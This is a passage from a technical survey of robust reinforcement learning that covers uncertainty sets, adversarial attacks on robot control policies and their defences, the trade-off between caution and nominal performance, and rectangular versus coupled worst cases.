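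| Visits per pair | L1 radius | Probability Nature can move | Nominal 0.9 can fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.165 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so 10 visits to a state-action pair rule out very little. Reducing the radius to 0.1 requires about 2,700 visits per pair, or 109,000 in total. If the agent has never tried a pair, the uncertainty set must contain every possible distribution over next states.

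The formula includes the factor S × A because the guarantee holds only if all 40 regions contain their true rows. If even one region misses, the policy's return can fall below its supposed worst case. A 95% region for a single pair would not need this factor, and its radius after 10 visits would be 1.41 instead of 1.65. But if each of 40 such regions had an independent 5% chance of missing its true row, all 40 would contain their true rows only 13% of the time. The formula therefore allows each pair an error probability of only 0.05/40, or 0.125%, which requires a larger radius.

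The factor 2^S has a larger effect. Half the L1 distance equals the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. S states form 2^S groups, and the bound has to hold for all of them. With 100 states instead of 10, the radius after 1,000 visits is 0.40.

The formula holds for any true distribution, so its radius is larger than necessary for most of them. If all ten next states are equally likely, the observed frequencies after 100 visits differ from the true probabilities by a total of about 0.24 on average, less than half the radius of 0.52. The formula also assumes independent samples from a fixed transition kernel. If a robot's joints wear during data collection, its kernel can fall outside the region no matter how many visits the robot makes.

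### Attacks on observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues named their model of false observations the state-adversarial MDP. Let ŝ be the false state, which the adversary picks from the permitted neighbourhood B(s) of the true state s. If the policy π stays fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the false states it can show. The policy's worst-case values satisfy

v(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

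A worst attack on a given policy therefore exists, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for it.

Finding the best policy against a fixed adversary is harder, because the agent gets only unreliable readings of the state and may need to remember earlier ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid that contains a target and several traps. The adversary can shift the agent's observed position by one square. Under this attack, the policy that is optimal without an attack repeatedly runs into a trap, while a controller with eight memory states earns nearly the full reward. The example uses no neural network, so the weakness is in the policy itself rather than in a network's approximation of it.

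The 2020 paper also proves a limit on the damage. An attack lowers a policy's value by at most

2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest reward × largest shift in the action probabilities

The shift here is the total-variation distance between the policy's action distributions at s and at a permitted ŝ. With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying the largest reward is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only for shifts below about 0.005. The bound was mainly used to motivate SA-PPO, a defence that penalises a policy for changing its action within the neighbourhood. SA-PPO builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used and simpler relative of TRPO.

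### Old defences against new attacks

Some early defences trained the policy on a "critic attack", which uses the gradient of a value network to find a harmful false state. When Zhang and colleagues applied this attack at every step of PPO training on Hopper, the policy's return without any attack fell from 3,168 to 6. In the 2021 experiments, a policy trained on a critic attack learned to hop, and its return without an attack was 2,755. Under the strongest of six attacks, its return was 291, compared with 636 for ordinary PPO. Critic-attack training also did worse than ordinary PPO on Walker2d, but better on Ant and HalfCheetah.

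One of the six attacks, which later papers call SA-RL, was new. It trains a neural network to choose the false states. Zhang and colleagues (2021) also used it in a defence, ATLA, which trains the policy and this adversary alternately. Their strongest version adds SA-PPO's penalty and a recurrent network that carries information from earlier steps.

A few months later, Sun, Zheng and colleagues introduced another learned attack, PA-AD, in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021). One part of PA-AD learns which direction to push the policy's action, and another computes the false state that pushes it furthest that way. This gives PA-AD a smaller space to search than SA-RL in Walker2d, where the policy controls 6 motors but observes 17 numbers. Unlike SA-RL, however, PA-AD needs access to the policy's network. A defence called PA-ATLA trains policies against PA-AD.

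The table shows mean returns on Walker2d with a budget of 0.05. "Robust Sarsa" is the strongest single attack from the 2020 paper. It learns a new value function for the frozen policy and uses that function's gradient.

| Policy | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
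| PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |

Within each row, the policy and the set of permitted disturbances stay the same. SA-PPO's worst-case return was therefore never above about 1,042, but the earlier attacks had not lowered its return that far. ATLA kept most of its return under SA-RL, the attack it had trained on, but lost two thirds of it under PA-AD. On Hopper, PA-ATLA, which had trained on PA-AD, earned 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL.

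In theory, SA-RL and PA-AD would each produce the strongest possible attacker if trained perfectly, so the gaps between them come from how well each search works in practice. Neither search is always better. Against an undefended HalfCheetah policy, SA-RL reduced the return to −660, while PA-AD reduced it only to −356.

### Thousands of attackers per policy

The strength of a learned attack also depends on training settings such as its learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 versions of PA-AD against each of six defended policies and compared the strongest 5% for each. These groups overlapped little, so settings that break one defence often fail against another. A defence can therefore look robust because nobody tuned the attack to it.

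Earlier studies typically tested a policy against 30 to 200 learned attackers. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 for each policy, made up of 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. Testing six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task.

Advis, the paper's defence, needs no adversary during training. It takes the actions recorded in ordinary PPO training and bounds how far a permitted false reading could shift the policy's output in each state. It uses these bounds to calculate the lowest probability an attack could give a good action and the highest it could give a bad one, then reweights the recorded returns accordingly. For example, if an attack could halve the probability of each of two successive good actions, the return that followed them counts for a quarter as much. Over many steps these weights become extreme, so Advis works with short stretches of each episode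 and raises the attack budget gradually during training.

The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any of the attackers. SA-Reg is the penalty from SA-PPO. Radial trains on a bound on the PPO loss under attack, and WocaR-RL trains a separate network to estimate worst-case values. SA-ATLA is the 2021 ATLA method without its memory or penalty.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
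|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Advis had the highest minimum on all three tasks, although its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between episodes. Without an attack, however, it had the lowest return on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d, so it gained part of its robustness by sacrificing ordinary performance.

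The ranking depends on how the results are summarised. On Walker2d, SA-Reg overtakes Advis when the score is averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers, which suggests that only a few attackers severely damaged the SA-Reg policy's performance. Those few would matter most for a safety-critical machine. The mean or median over all attackers can hide their effect completely. In one comparison of five policies, a policy with catastrophic failures ranked first on both measures.

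Andam and colleagues chose each method's training settings using the same attackers they report results for, so the minimum returns are probably somewhat too high. All 2,328 attackers come from three families, and a new kind of attack could lower the returns, as happened with SA-PPO.

### Overfitting to one adversary

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate overfitting with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. It still leans north when the wind stops, and may fall over. Adding noise to the adversary's action at each step, the usual way to make it random, does not help much. With little noise the robot can still predict the wind, and with a lot of noise the gusts cancel out. In both cases, the robot does not learn that a strong, steady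 wind could come from either side.

Their method, RAP, trains the protagonist against a population of adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. Once the robot can resist the north wind, an adversary that blows from the south does more damage, so the population should spread out. But the objective doesn't reward variety, which comes only from the adversaries' different starting points and the randomness of training. Each adversary also learns only from its own episodes, so a larger population leaves each one with fewer episodes to learn from.

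Vinitsky and colleagues found that policies trained against a single adversary were still easy for new adversaries to exploit, while RAP policies held up against them. But RAP averages over its whole population, so weak adversaries count as much as strong ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) instead average over the k adversaries that currently do the most harm, and update only those. Their method, ROLAH, is meant as a compromise between the single worst case, which may be unrealistic, and the average over all adversaries.

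Their theory gives limited support for using small populations of adversaries. One theorem considers adversaries drawn at random and held fixed. If each draw has a 5% chance of landing close enough to the worst adversary, 59 draws will include at least one such adversary with 95% probability. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, the chance per draw could be far smaller. They present another theorem as showing that the required number of adversaries is modest, but it gives only a lower bound on that number, so it cannot show that a few are enough.

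In the experiments, the adversaries applied forces to the robot as in RARL. Dong and colleagues then froze each policy and trained new adversaries against it. The table shows normalised returns without disturbance, followed by returns under the worst new adversary.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.78 → 0.42 | 0.77 → 0.16 | 0.85 → 0.36 |
| RARL | 0.79 → 0.54 | 0.72 → 0.19 | 0.84 → 0.34 |
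| RAP | 0.84 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.34 |
| ROLAH | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 0.52 | 0.84 → 0.68 |

On Walker2d, RAP halved the undisturbed return and gained nothing under attack. This looks more like failed training than caution, since ROLAH did better on both measures with the same kind of adversary. The poor result may also be partly due to the set-up, because RAP's own experiments used a different learning algorithm and adversaries that acted through the robot's motors. The standard deviations on Walker2d are also large, up to 0.44 for the undisturbed returns.

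A variant of ROLAH that updated every adversary in each round also failed. On Hopper, it did badly even against the worst adversary from its own training. This may be because a group of improving adversaries overwhelms the protagonist, as a single strong one can.

Fictitious self-play keeps old attacks in use instead of adding more adversaries. One adversary network learns the most harmful attack on the current policy, and a second imitates the first one's average past behaviour. The protagonist trains against both, so it loses reward if it stops defending against earlier attacks. Policies can also specialise in one size of attack, which a later section covers.

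### When robustness transfers

An added force can exactly reproduce the effect of some errors in a simulator's physics. Suppose a motor pushes a cart of mass 1 with force u. If the mass doubles, the acceleration falls from u to u/2, as if an adversary had pushed back with a force of u/2. If the mass halves, the acceleration rises to 2u, as if the adversary had added a force of u. An adversary with a force limit of 1 can therefore imitate the heavier cart for motor forces up to 2, but the lighter cart only for motor forces up to 1.

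The adversary must also apply force where the change it is meant to imitate would act. In RARL's Hopper task, the adversary pushes only on the foot, while a heavier torso adds a load at the top. A control delay is even harder to imitate because its effect depends on earlier commands, which an adversary cannot observe if it sees only the current state. Even when the forces can imitate a change, the guarantee covers that change only if training found the worst permitted force. Robustness to changes outside the guarantee has to be tested.

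The tests so far are fairly encouraging for mass and friction. For their final tests, Vinitsky and colleagues held out eight combinations of mass and friction that they thought their adversaries probably could not produce. RAP did about as well on these as domain randomisation, which trained policies directly on varied masses and frictions. Dong and colleagues trained with forces at a single mass and friction, then varied both in testing. ROLAH did clearly better than RARL and RAP on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and about as well on Walker2d. CoDRA's training with forces also carried over to most changes of mass on the double pendulum, with one clear exception.

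Transfer also depends on what the attack changes. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) trained policies to drive on a simulated four-lane highway in light traffic and tested them in traffic twice as dense. During training, the attacks moved nearby cars or changed their speeds. Fictitious self-play did better than RARL, and its policy drove about 1,600 metres in the dense traffic. The distance rose to 2,000 metres when the adversary also earned a reward for keeping its disturbances small.

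A simpler attack worked better than both. It used the gradient of the policy's own value network to find which changes to the surrounding cars would make the situation look worst, then made those changes in the simulator. Policies trained this way did as well in dense traffic as policies trained in dense traffic. Training did not help when the researchers used the same gradient to change only the policy's observations, not the cars themselves. They suggest that the policy learned to treat dangerous-looking situations as safe because the danger it observed was not real.

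These highway results are not a fully blind test, because Schott and colleagues compared attack strengths by how well the policies performed in dense traffic and reported the best one for each method. A designer who does not know the deployment conditions cannot choose the attack strength this way.

A learned attack targets the weak points of a particular policy, whereas denser traffic or a heavier torso only makes the task harder. This may be why policies trained with forces often coped with masses and frictions not seen in training, while ATLA failed against a new attack that stayed within its training budget. Success under changed physics is therefore weak evidence that a policy can withstand a deliberate attacker.

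## Why a larger uncertainty set produces a more cautious policy

Enlarging an uncertainty set gives Nature more transition kernels to choose from, so the best worst-case return can only fall or stay the same. But the policy may stay the same over a wide range of radii and then change completely, and its nominal return can rise as the set grows.

### Why the best worst-case return cannot rise

Let 𝒫₂ be an uncertainty set that contains every kernel in a smaller set 𝒫₁. Write W₁(π) and W₂(π) for the worst-case returns of a policy π over the two sets. When Nature chooses from 𝒫₂, it can still pick any kernel in 𝒫₁, so W₂(π) ≤ W₁(π) for every policy. Now let π₂ be the policy with the highest worst-case return over 𝒫₂. Then

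W₂(π₂) ≤ W₁(π₂) ≤ max over π of W₁(π)

The worst-case return of π₂ over 𝒫₂ is no higher than its worst-case return over 𝒫₁, which is no higher than that of the best policy for 𝒫₁. The best worst-case return stays the same if the added kernels do not lower the worst-case return of some optimal policy for 𝒫₁. The proof doesn't use rectangularity or any particular distance, but it assumes exact solutions. In an experiment, a policy trained with a small radius can have a lower worst-case return than one trained with a large radius, because training may stop before reaching the optimum.

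How fast the worst case falls as the uncertainty set grows depends on the distance used to define the set. In a total-variation ball, the worst expected value at a single step falls in proportion to the radius wherever the earlier penalty formula holds. In a KL ball, it falls fastest when the radius is near zero. For a small radius ε, the worst expected value is roughly the mean minus √(2ε) standard deviations of the next value. A radius of 0.01 therefore lowers it by about 0.14 standard deviations, and a radius four times as large lowers it by only twice as much.

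Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, derive the slope for the whole return. For a fixed policy and a KL set, a small increase in the radius lowers the worst-case return at a rate of γ/(1 − γ) times the average of λ, which sets how strongly Nature reweights the next states. Since λ is never negative, the worst-case return never rises as the radius grows. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a small change in the radius can have a large effect on long tasks.

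### A bridge, a detour and waiting

None of this determines the nominal return, which depends on which policy has the highest worst-case return. Suppose that a delivery robot makes a single choice. Crossing a bridge pays 10 with probability 0.98 and −100 otherwise, for a nominal return of 7.8. A detour pays 5, or −10 if it fails, and its nominal failure probability is 0. Waiting always pays 0. The uncertainty set lets Nature move a probability of up to ε from success to failure on either route, so the worst-case returns are:

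bridge: 7.8 − 110ε

detour: 5 − 15ε

waiting: 0

| ε | Bridge | Detour | Waiting | Robust choice | Its nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 5 | 0 | bridge | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 4.85 | 0 | bridge | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 4.25 | 0 | detour | 5 |
| 0.20 | −14.2 | 2 | 0 | detour | 5 |
| 0.40 | −36.2 | −1 | 0 | waiting | 0 |

The policy switches from the bridge to the detour at ε ≈ 0.029, and from the detour to waiting at ε = 1/3. The loss in nominal return is zero before the first switch, 2.8 (36% of the best nominal return) between the two switches, and the full 7.8 after the second.

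At ε ≈ 0.029 the bridge and the detour have the same worst-case return, about 4.56, so the best worst-case return doesn't jump when the robot switches to the detour. But the nominal return drops from 7.8 to 5. If a designer raises ε from 0.029 to 0.030, the robot gives up 2.8 of nominal return to improve its worst case by only 0.05. A policy with a continuous choice, such as how fast to drive, may change more gradually.

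The detour is better than the bridge only if the true shift is large enough. If the designer chose ε = 0.05 but the true shift is only 0.01, the bridge would earn 6.7 and the detour earns 4.85, so the robot loses an average of 1.85 per trip by taking the detour. If the true shift is 0.05, the detour earns 1.95 more than the bridge.

A cautious policy can also lose very little performance under the nominal model. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which going left is best under the nominal model but does much worse in a slightly changed environment. Going right is almost as good under the nominal model and is best in the changed one.

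Sometimes a larger set doesn't change the policy. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) tests uncertainty sets of three sizes. For a set that links the transition probabilities of different states, the best worst-case return fell from 94.40 to 92.21 and then 90.04 as the set grew. The nominal policy had exactly these worst-case returns, so it was already optimal for the worst case. For an s-rectangular set, the robust policy did better than the nominal one, but even at the largest size it raised the worst-case return only from 85.46 to 86.62.

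The robust policy's nominal return can even recover as the set grows. Suppose a gamble returns 15 or 1 with equal nominal probability, and a steadier option returns 5, or 0 if it fails, with a nominal failure probability of 0. The gamble's worst-case return is 8 − 14ε until ε reaches 0.5, then stays at 1 because all the probability is already on the lower return. The steadier option's worst-case return is 5 − 5ε. The robust policy therefore takes the gamble when ε is below 1/3, the steadier option when ε is between 1/3 and 0.8, and the gamble again when ε is above 0.8. Its nominal return goes from 8 to 5 and back to 8.

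### When the adversary can ruin every action

Waiting is safe in the bridge example only because the uncertainty set contains no model in which it fails. Suppose instead that Nature can make every option fail with certainty, and that every failure gives a return of −100. All three options then have the same worst-case return, so they are all optimal under the robust objective, as would be an action that fails under every model. The algorithm's choice may depend on rounding or on the order in which it lists the actions, unless the designer adds a tie-breaking rule, which a later section covers.

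Tasks with many steps lose this guidance gradually. If a total-variation ball lets probability move to any state, the worst expected next value is

σ × (lowest value of any state) + (1 − σ) × (average over the worst 1 − σ share of nominal outcomes)

The term containing the lowest value is the same for every action, so only the other term can distinguish between actions, and its weight shrinks as the radius σ grows. A difference in return n steps ahead therefore keeps at most [γ(1 − σ)]ⁿ of its size. With γ = 0.99 and n = 10, this fraction is 0.90 for σ = 0, 0.32 for σ = 0.1 and 0.0009 for σ = 0.5.

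The limit on how much values can differ between states shrinks in the same way. This limit explained why Shi and colleagues needed fewer samples. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, it is only about 2. If a neural network estimates the values, its errors can easily be larger than the differences between them.

Very wide total-variation sets make a policy short-sighted rather than cautious. At σ = 1, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It has no reason to stay away from a ledge, because the model allows it to fall from any state. Sets that keep impossible transitions impossible, such as KL balls, don't have this problem.

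### What happens to measured returns as the radius grows

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses a task similar to the bridge example. Four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. When more agents choose the risky action, rewards can be higher, but the group is more likely to fall into a trap. If all four choose it, the trap probability is 0.6 under the nominal model and 1 after a shift of 0.4. The table shows the mean returns of policies trained with different total-variation radii.

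| Training radius | Nominal return | Return after a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

A radius of 0.1 gave most of the protection and reduced the nominal return by about 5%. Beyond 0.2 both columns barely changed, probably because the agents had already settled on mostly safe actions. The results come from only three training runs per radius and vary widely, so the nominal loss in this table could be due to chance. In a larger test of the policies trained with radii 0 and 0.3, the nominal returns were 0.392 and 0.338. The robust policy had the higher return once the shift exceeded about 0.1.

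Returns under perturbation can also fall if the radius is too large. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for Hopper with changed torso masses, robustness improved with the radius, held steady between 0.045 and 0.075, and was worse at 0.12. This is consistent with the max-min theory, because such tests measure performance under particular changes, which may be much milder than the worst case in the set. The robot in the bridge example has the same problem if it prepares for ε = 0.4 and meets a shift of 0.01.

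The best radius in one study is a poor predictor of the best radius in another. In a pole-balancing task, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) found that the gains levelled off at total-variation radii of around 0.4 to 0.6. *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (2026) found the best average outcome at an L1 radius of 1.70, close to the maximum of 2. Its uncertainty set is less extreme than the radius alone implies, because it excludes transitions that are impossible under the nominal model, such as a healthy person developing advanced cancer within a single year.

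The screening study simulated heavy smokers from the age of 50 and compared robust policies with the existing nominal one. In the main test, the best robust policy added 0.039 quality-adjusted life years per woman and 0.049 per man, or about two to two and a half weeks. At a radius of 1.90, the gain for women fell to 0.033. In this study, caution about undetected cancer meant more intervention. With larger errors in the disease model, the policy for a radius of 1.70 led to 13 fewer lung cancer deaths per 100,000 women, but also 1,254 more false positives.

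However, much of this gain may not come from robustness. For women, the gain was just as large (0.040) when the test models were almost identical to the nominal model, so the nominal policy was probably not quite optimal even under that model. This could be because the study used an approximate solution method, which computes values only at selected beliefs about the patient's health.

Satheesh and colleagues found a much larger loss in performance with neural networks. They compared ordinary PPO with two robust versions, one with a large fixed KL radius and one whose radius increased during training. The table shows mean returns over five seeds, first when the simulator's physical parameters varied by up to 10% and then when they varied by up to 50%.

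| Task | Ordinary PPO | Large fixed radius | Growing radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,083 → 416 | 529 → 267 | 1,280 → 474 |
| Walker2d | 1,625 → 611 | 477 → 293 | 2,015 → 636 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,468 → 386 | 1,517 → 478 | 2,339 → 935 |
| Humanoid | 133 → 127 | 132 → 128 | 216 → 215 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with the large fixed radius did worse than policies trained without robustness, even when the physics changed by up to 50%. The success of the growing radius suggests that unstable training caused part of this loss. But the comparison doesn't show how much, because the update rule balances the target radius against the performance lost to robustness, so the radius tends to settle below the target. The policy with the growing radius may therefore have done better partly because it trained against a smaller set.

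How cautious the policy becomes depends on how often the adversary acts as well as how strongly. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, found that attacks in states where the robot was already stable made the policy too conservative and much worse when disturbances were small. Limiting attacks to vulnerable states avoided this.

### When robust training raises the nominal return

Robust training can also improve performance under the nominal model, as in some of the earlier experiments. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) tests a robust form of Q-learning on the cart-pole task. Ordinary Q-learning stores an estimated return for each action in each state, and updates an estimate using the value of the next state. The robust version instead uses a pessimistic average of the values in a small neighbourhood of that state. The table shows the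 scores from ten trials.

| Test | Ordinary Q-learning | Robust Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original cart-pole | 469 ± 19 | 487 ± 9 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 188 ± 29 | 394 ± 12 |
| Pole half as long | 356 ± 29 | 443 ± 10 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 271 ± 21 | 418 ± 14 |

The robust policy did better in every test, including the one in the unchanged environment. Its lead of 18 in that test is small compared with the variation between trials, but its lead of 206 with the heavy pole is not. If the smaller lead is real, ordinary Q-learning did not find the best policy for the unchanged environment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the perturbations made the algorithm explore more.

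Regularisation is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues prove that, for small radii, their robust objective is close to the ordinary one plus a penalty. Depending on the settings, the penalty grows with how steeply the loss changes under small changes in the data, or with how much this slope varies between directions. In the cart-pole task, such a penalty would favour states in which a small error in the angle does little harm, such as those with the pole nearly upright. This also helps on the original task, because a learned policy makes small errors of its own. The pessimistic average may also reduce the effect of individual table entries that are too high by chance, which ordinary Q-learning tends to exploit.

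Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, make this link exact by proving that regularised MDPs are robust MDPs with uncertain rewards. The robust objective then favours random choices for the same reason as in the earlier coin-toss example. SAC similarly rewards randomness, but to make learning more stable.

Neural-network policies can benefit in the same way. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its robust version of PPO outperformed the other methods both with and without attacks on the actions. On Walker2d, it scored 1,936 under the strongest attack, versus 1,415 for the best alternative.

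These results are good evidence that robustness does not always lower measured nominal performance. They are much weaker evidence about wide sets, because Wang and colleagues did not vary the radius in the cart-pole test, and a large penalty can hide real differences between actions even if a small one removes errors.

### The case for wide sets

A wide uncertainty set is easiest to justify when failure would be disastrous and nobody knows how likely it is. Suppose the bridge's nominal failure probability of 0.02 comes from one failure in 50 crossings. At 95% confidence, this record rules out only failure probabilities above about 0.09. At 0.09, crossing the bridge earns roughly nothing on average, because the occasional loss of 100 cancels the gains from successful trips. A radius of 0.07 includes this value, so the robust policy takes the detour. This gives up 2.8 in expected reward under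 the nominal model, which is reasonable given how little the designer knows about the bridge.

This argument becomes stronger as the possible loss grows. With a loss of 100, an error of 0.01 in the failure probability changes the bridge's expected return by 1.1. If a failure destroys an expensive robot and the loss is 1,000, the same error changes the expected return by 10.1, which is more than the reward for a successful crossing. Designers also have the least data on rare failures.

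Irreversible losses make averages less useful. Even if the failure probability really is 0.02, a robot has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 crossings. But irreversibility alone doesn't require a wide set, since the designer can include the full loss in the reward. With a loss of 1,000, the bridge's nominal return is −10.2, so the detour is better even under the nominal objective. A designer who can assign believable probabilities to different failure rates can also average over them, as domain randomisation does. A wide set is hardest to replace when no one can supply those probabilities.

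Without this protection, a policy can do much worse in the worst case. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* constructs an uncertainty set with only two kernels in which the worst-case return of the best nominal policy falls short of the robust optimum by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). This shortfall is as large, up to a constant factor, as that from choosing a policy arbitrarily. The example does not show that such cases are common.

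More data can reduce the performance lost to caution, but a designer with a fixed amount of data has to compromise. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves that an uncertainty set with a smaller radius gives a tighter bound on how far the robust policy is from the true optimum, but less confidence that the bound holds. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, warn that a set that excludes the truth can lead to catastrophic decisions. They add that researchers have paid less attention to sets that are too large, which can lead to unnecessary investment in power grids or to warehouses full of unsold stock.

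In some applications, a robust policy gives up very little performance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) trained treatment policies on simulated patients and reports almost no such loss. At a test radius of 0.25, patients went 46.6 months without disease progression under the robust policy and 39.1 months under the nominal one. The robust policies had a harm rate of at most 1.7% at every radius, while the nominal policy's rate rose from 8.9% without a shift to 29.1% at the largest shift. The best training radius also grew with the size of the shift, so a wide set helped when the patients differed a lot from the model.

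The same reasoning also limits how wide a set should be. Suppose the robot has taken the detour 50 times without a failure. With 95% confidence, this rules out failure probabilities above about 0.06, and at 0.06 the detour still earns 4.1. The robot would wait only if the set allowed the detour to fail at least a third of the time. If the true failure rate were one third, the chance of 50 trips without a failure would be about 1 in 640 million.

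## Worst cases that are independent across states and over time

The radius of an uncertainty set limits how far each transition probability can move, but the set's shape determines which moves can happen together. A rectangular set lets every state, or every state–action pair, take its worst probabilities at once. A coupled set links the probabilities, so a change that hurts the agent in one state may help it in another. Two sets can therefore allow the same range for every probability and still have very different worst cases.

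### One unknown parameter

The example from Grand-Clément in which memory raised the worst-case return shows how much the shape of the uncertainty set can matter. The agent starts in s₀ and picks one of two actions. One leads to a good state G and the other to a bad state B, and an unknown parameter p determines which. Action 1 leads to G when p = 1, and action 2 does when p = 0. The agent then always returns to s₀, earning 1 from G and nothing from B.

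The agent can earn a reward only at every second step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knows p collects all of these rewards:

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74

Now suppose that p is unknown but stays the same for the whole run. A policy without memory that takes action 1 with probability x reaches G with probability x if p = 1 and 1 − x if p = 0. Its worst case is the smaller of these two probabilities, so the best choice is x = 1/2, which gives half of 4.74, or 2.37.

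A policy with memory also starts with a coin toss, so on average it earns half of the first reward, or 0.45. But the state it reaches reveals p, so from then on it takes the right action and collects all the remaining rewards, which are worth 3.84. Its worst-case return is therefore 4.29.

If each action can instead fail independently of the other, each probability has the same range as before, but Nature can now make both actions lead to B. Every policy, with or without memory, then earns 0.

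A designer can make the uncertainty set too broad without noticing. Suppose a cart's motor may be wired backwards, so that "left" pushes right and "right" pushes left. If the designer treats the uncertainty about each command separately, the set also includes a motor that pushes left whatever the command, and no policy can balance a pole on a cart with that motor.

### Changes during a run

Nature kept p fixed in the calculation above. If p can change each time the agent returns to s₀, the agent can no longer learn anything useful about later transitions from the first one. The table compares the best worst-case returns.

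| What Nature can do | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Choose p once | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Choose p at every visit, before the agent acts | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Choose p at every visit, after seeing the action | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a single parameter is as damaging as two independent failures, because Nature can always pick the value that makes the chosen action fail.

Grand-Clément proves a general version of this. If Nature sees the state and the action before it picks a kernel for the next step, the best worst-case return is the same as for a fixed kernel from the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the original set. If Nature sees only the state, a policy without memory has the same worst-case return as it would against a fixed kernel from the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original, and memory doesn't help. In both cases, variation over time removes any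 coupling between states that the designer built into the set.

These results show when a time-varying Nature is no worse than a fixed one. If a closed and bounded set is sa-rectangular, variation over time does not lower the best worst-case return. If the set is s-rectangular, the effect depends on whether Nature sees the action before it picks the kernel. When Nature does not see the action, variation does not lower the best worst-case return over a convex set. Over a nonconvex set, as in the example with p, it hurts only policies that rely on memory. When Nature sees the action, the return can fall even for policies without memory, as in the last row of the table. If the set is coupled across states, variation can lower the return of any policy. In the earlier two-state example, alternating between two kernels reduced the return from 4.99 to 0.

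To alternate in that way, Nature has to know which state the agent is in. Grand-Clément also considers a Nature that must choose the kernel before it sees the current state, and so acts on a belief about where the agent is. If a coin toss hidden from Nature decides the starting state, the worst-case return in the two-state example rises from 0 to 0.5, because Nature has to guess at the first step. It then learns the state and can alternate as before. Against this kind of Nature, the agent may need a policy that changes over time. In one example with γ = 1/2, the best such policy has a worst-case return of 0.3125, compared with 0.3 for the best stationary policy.

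Random variation does much less harm than variation chosen by an adversary. If a new kernel is drawn independently at every step from a fixed distribution, and the agent does not observe the draws, the expected return depends only on the average kernel. For example, if a fair coin sets p at every visit, every policy has an expected return of 2.37, including one that would have a return of zero against an adversary.

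Whether it is realistic to let a disturbance vary at every step depends on the disturbance. Wind can change from one step to the next, but a robot's mass usually cannot, so letting an adversary reset the mass at every step is too pessimistic. However, allowing these changes makes the problem easier to solve, because the enlarged uncertainty set is rectangular.

### Limiting the number of deviations

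Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, looked for an uncertainty set that is less pessimistic than a rectangular one but still leaves the problem practical to solve. They start from a rectangular set and allow the kernel to depart from its nominal values at most D times. This gives the nominal problem when D = 0 and the ordinary rectangular problem when D equals the number of steps in the task.

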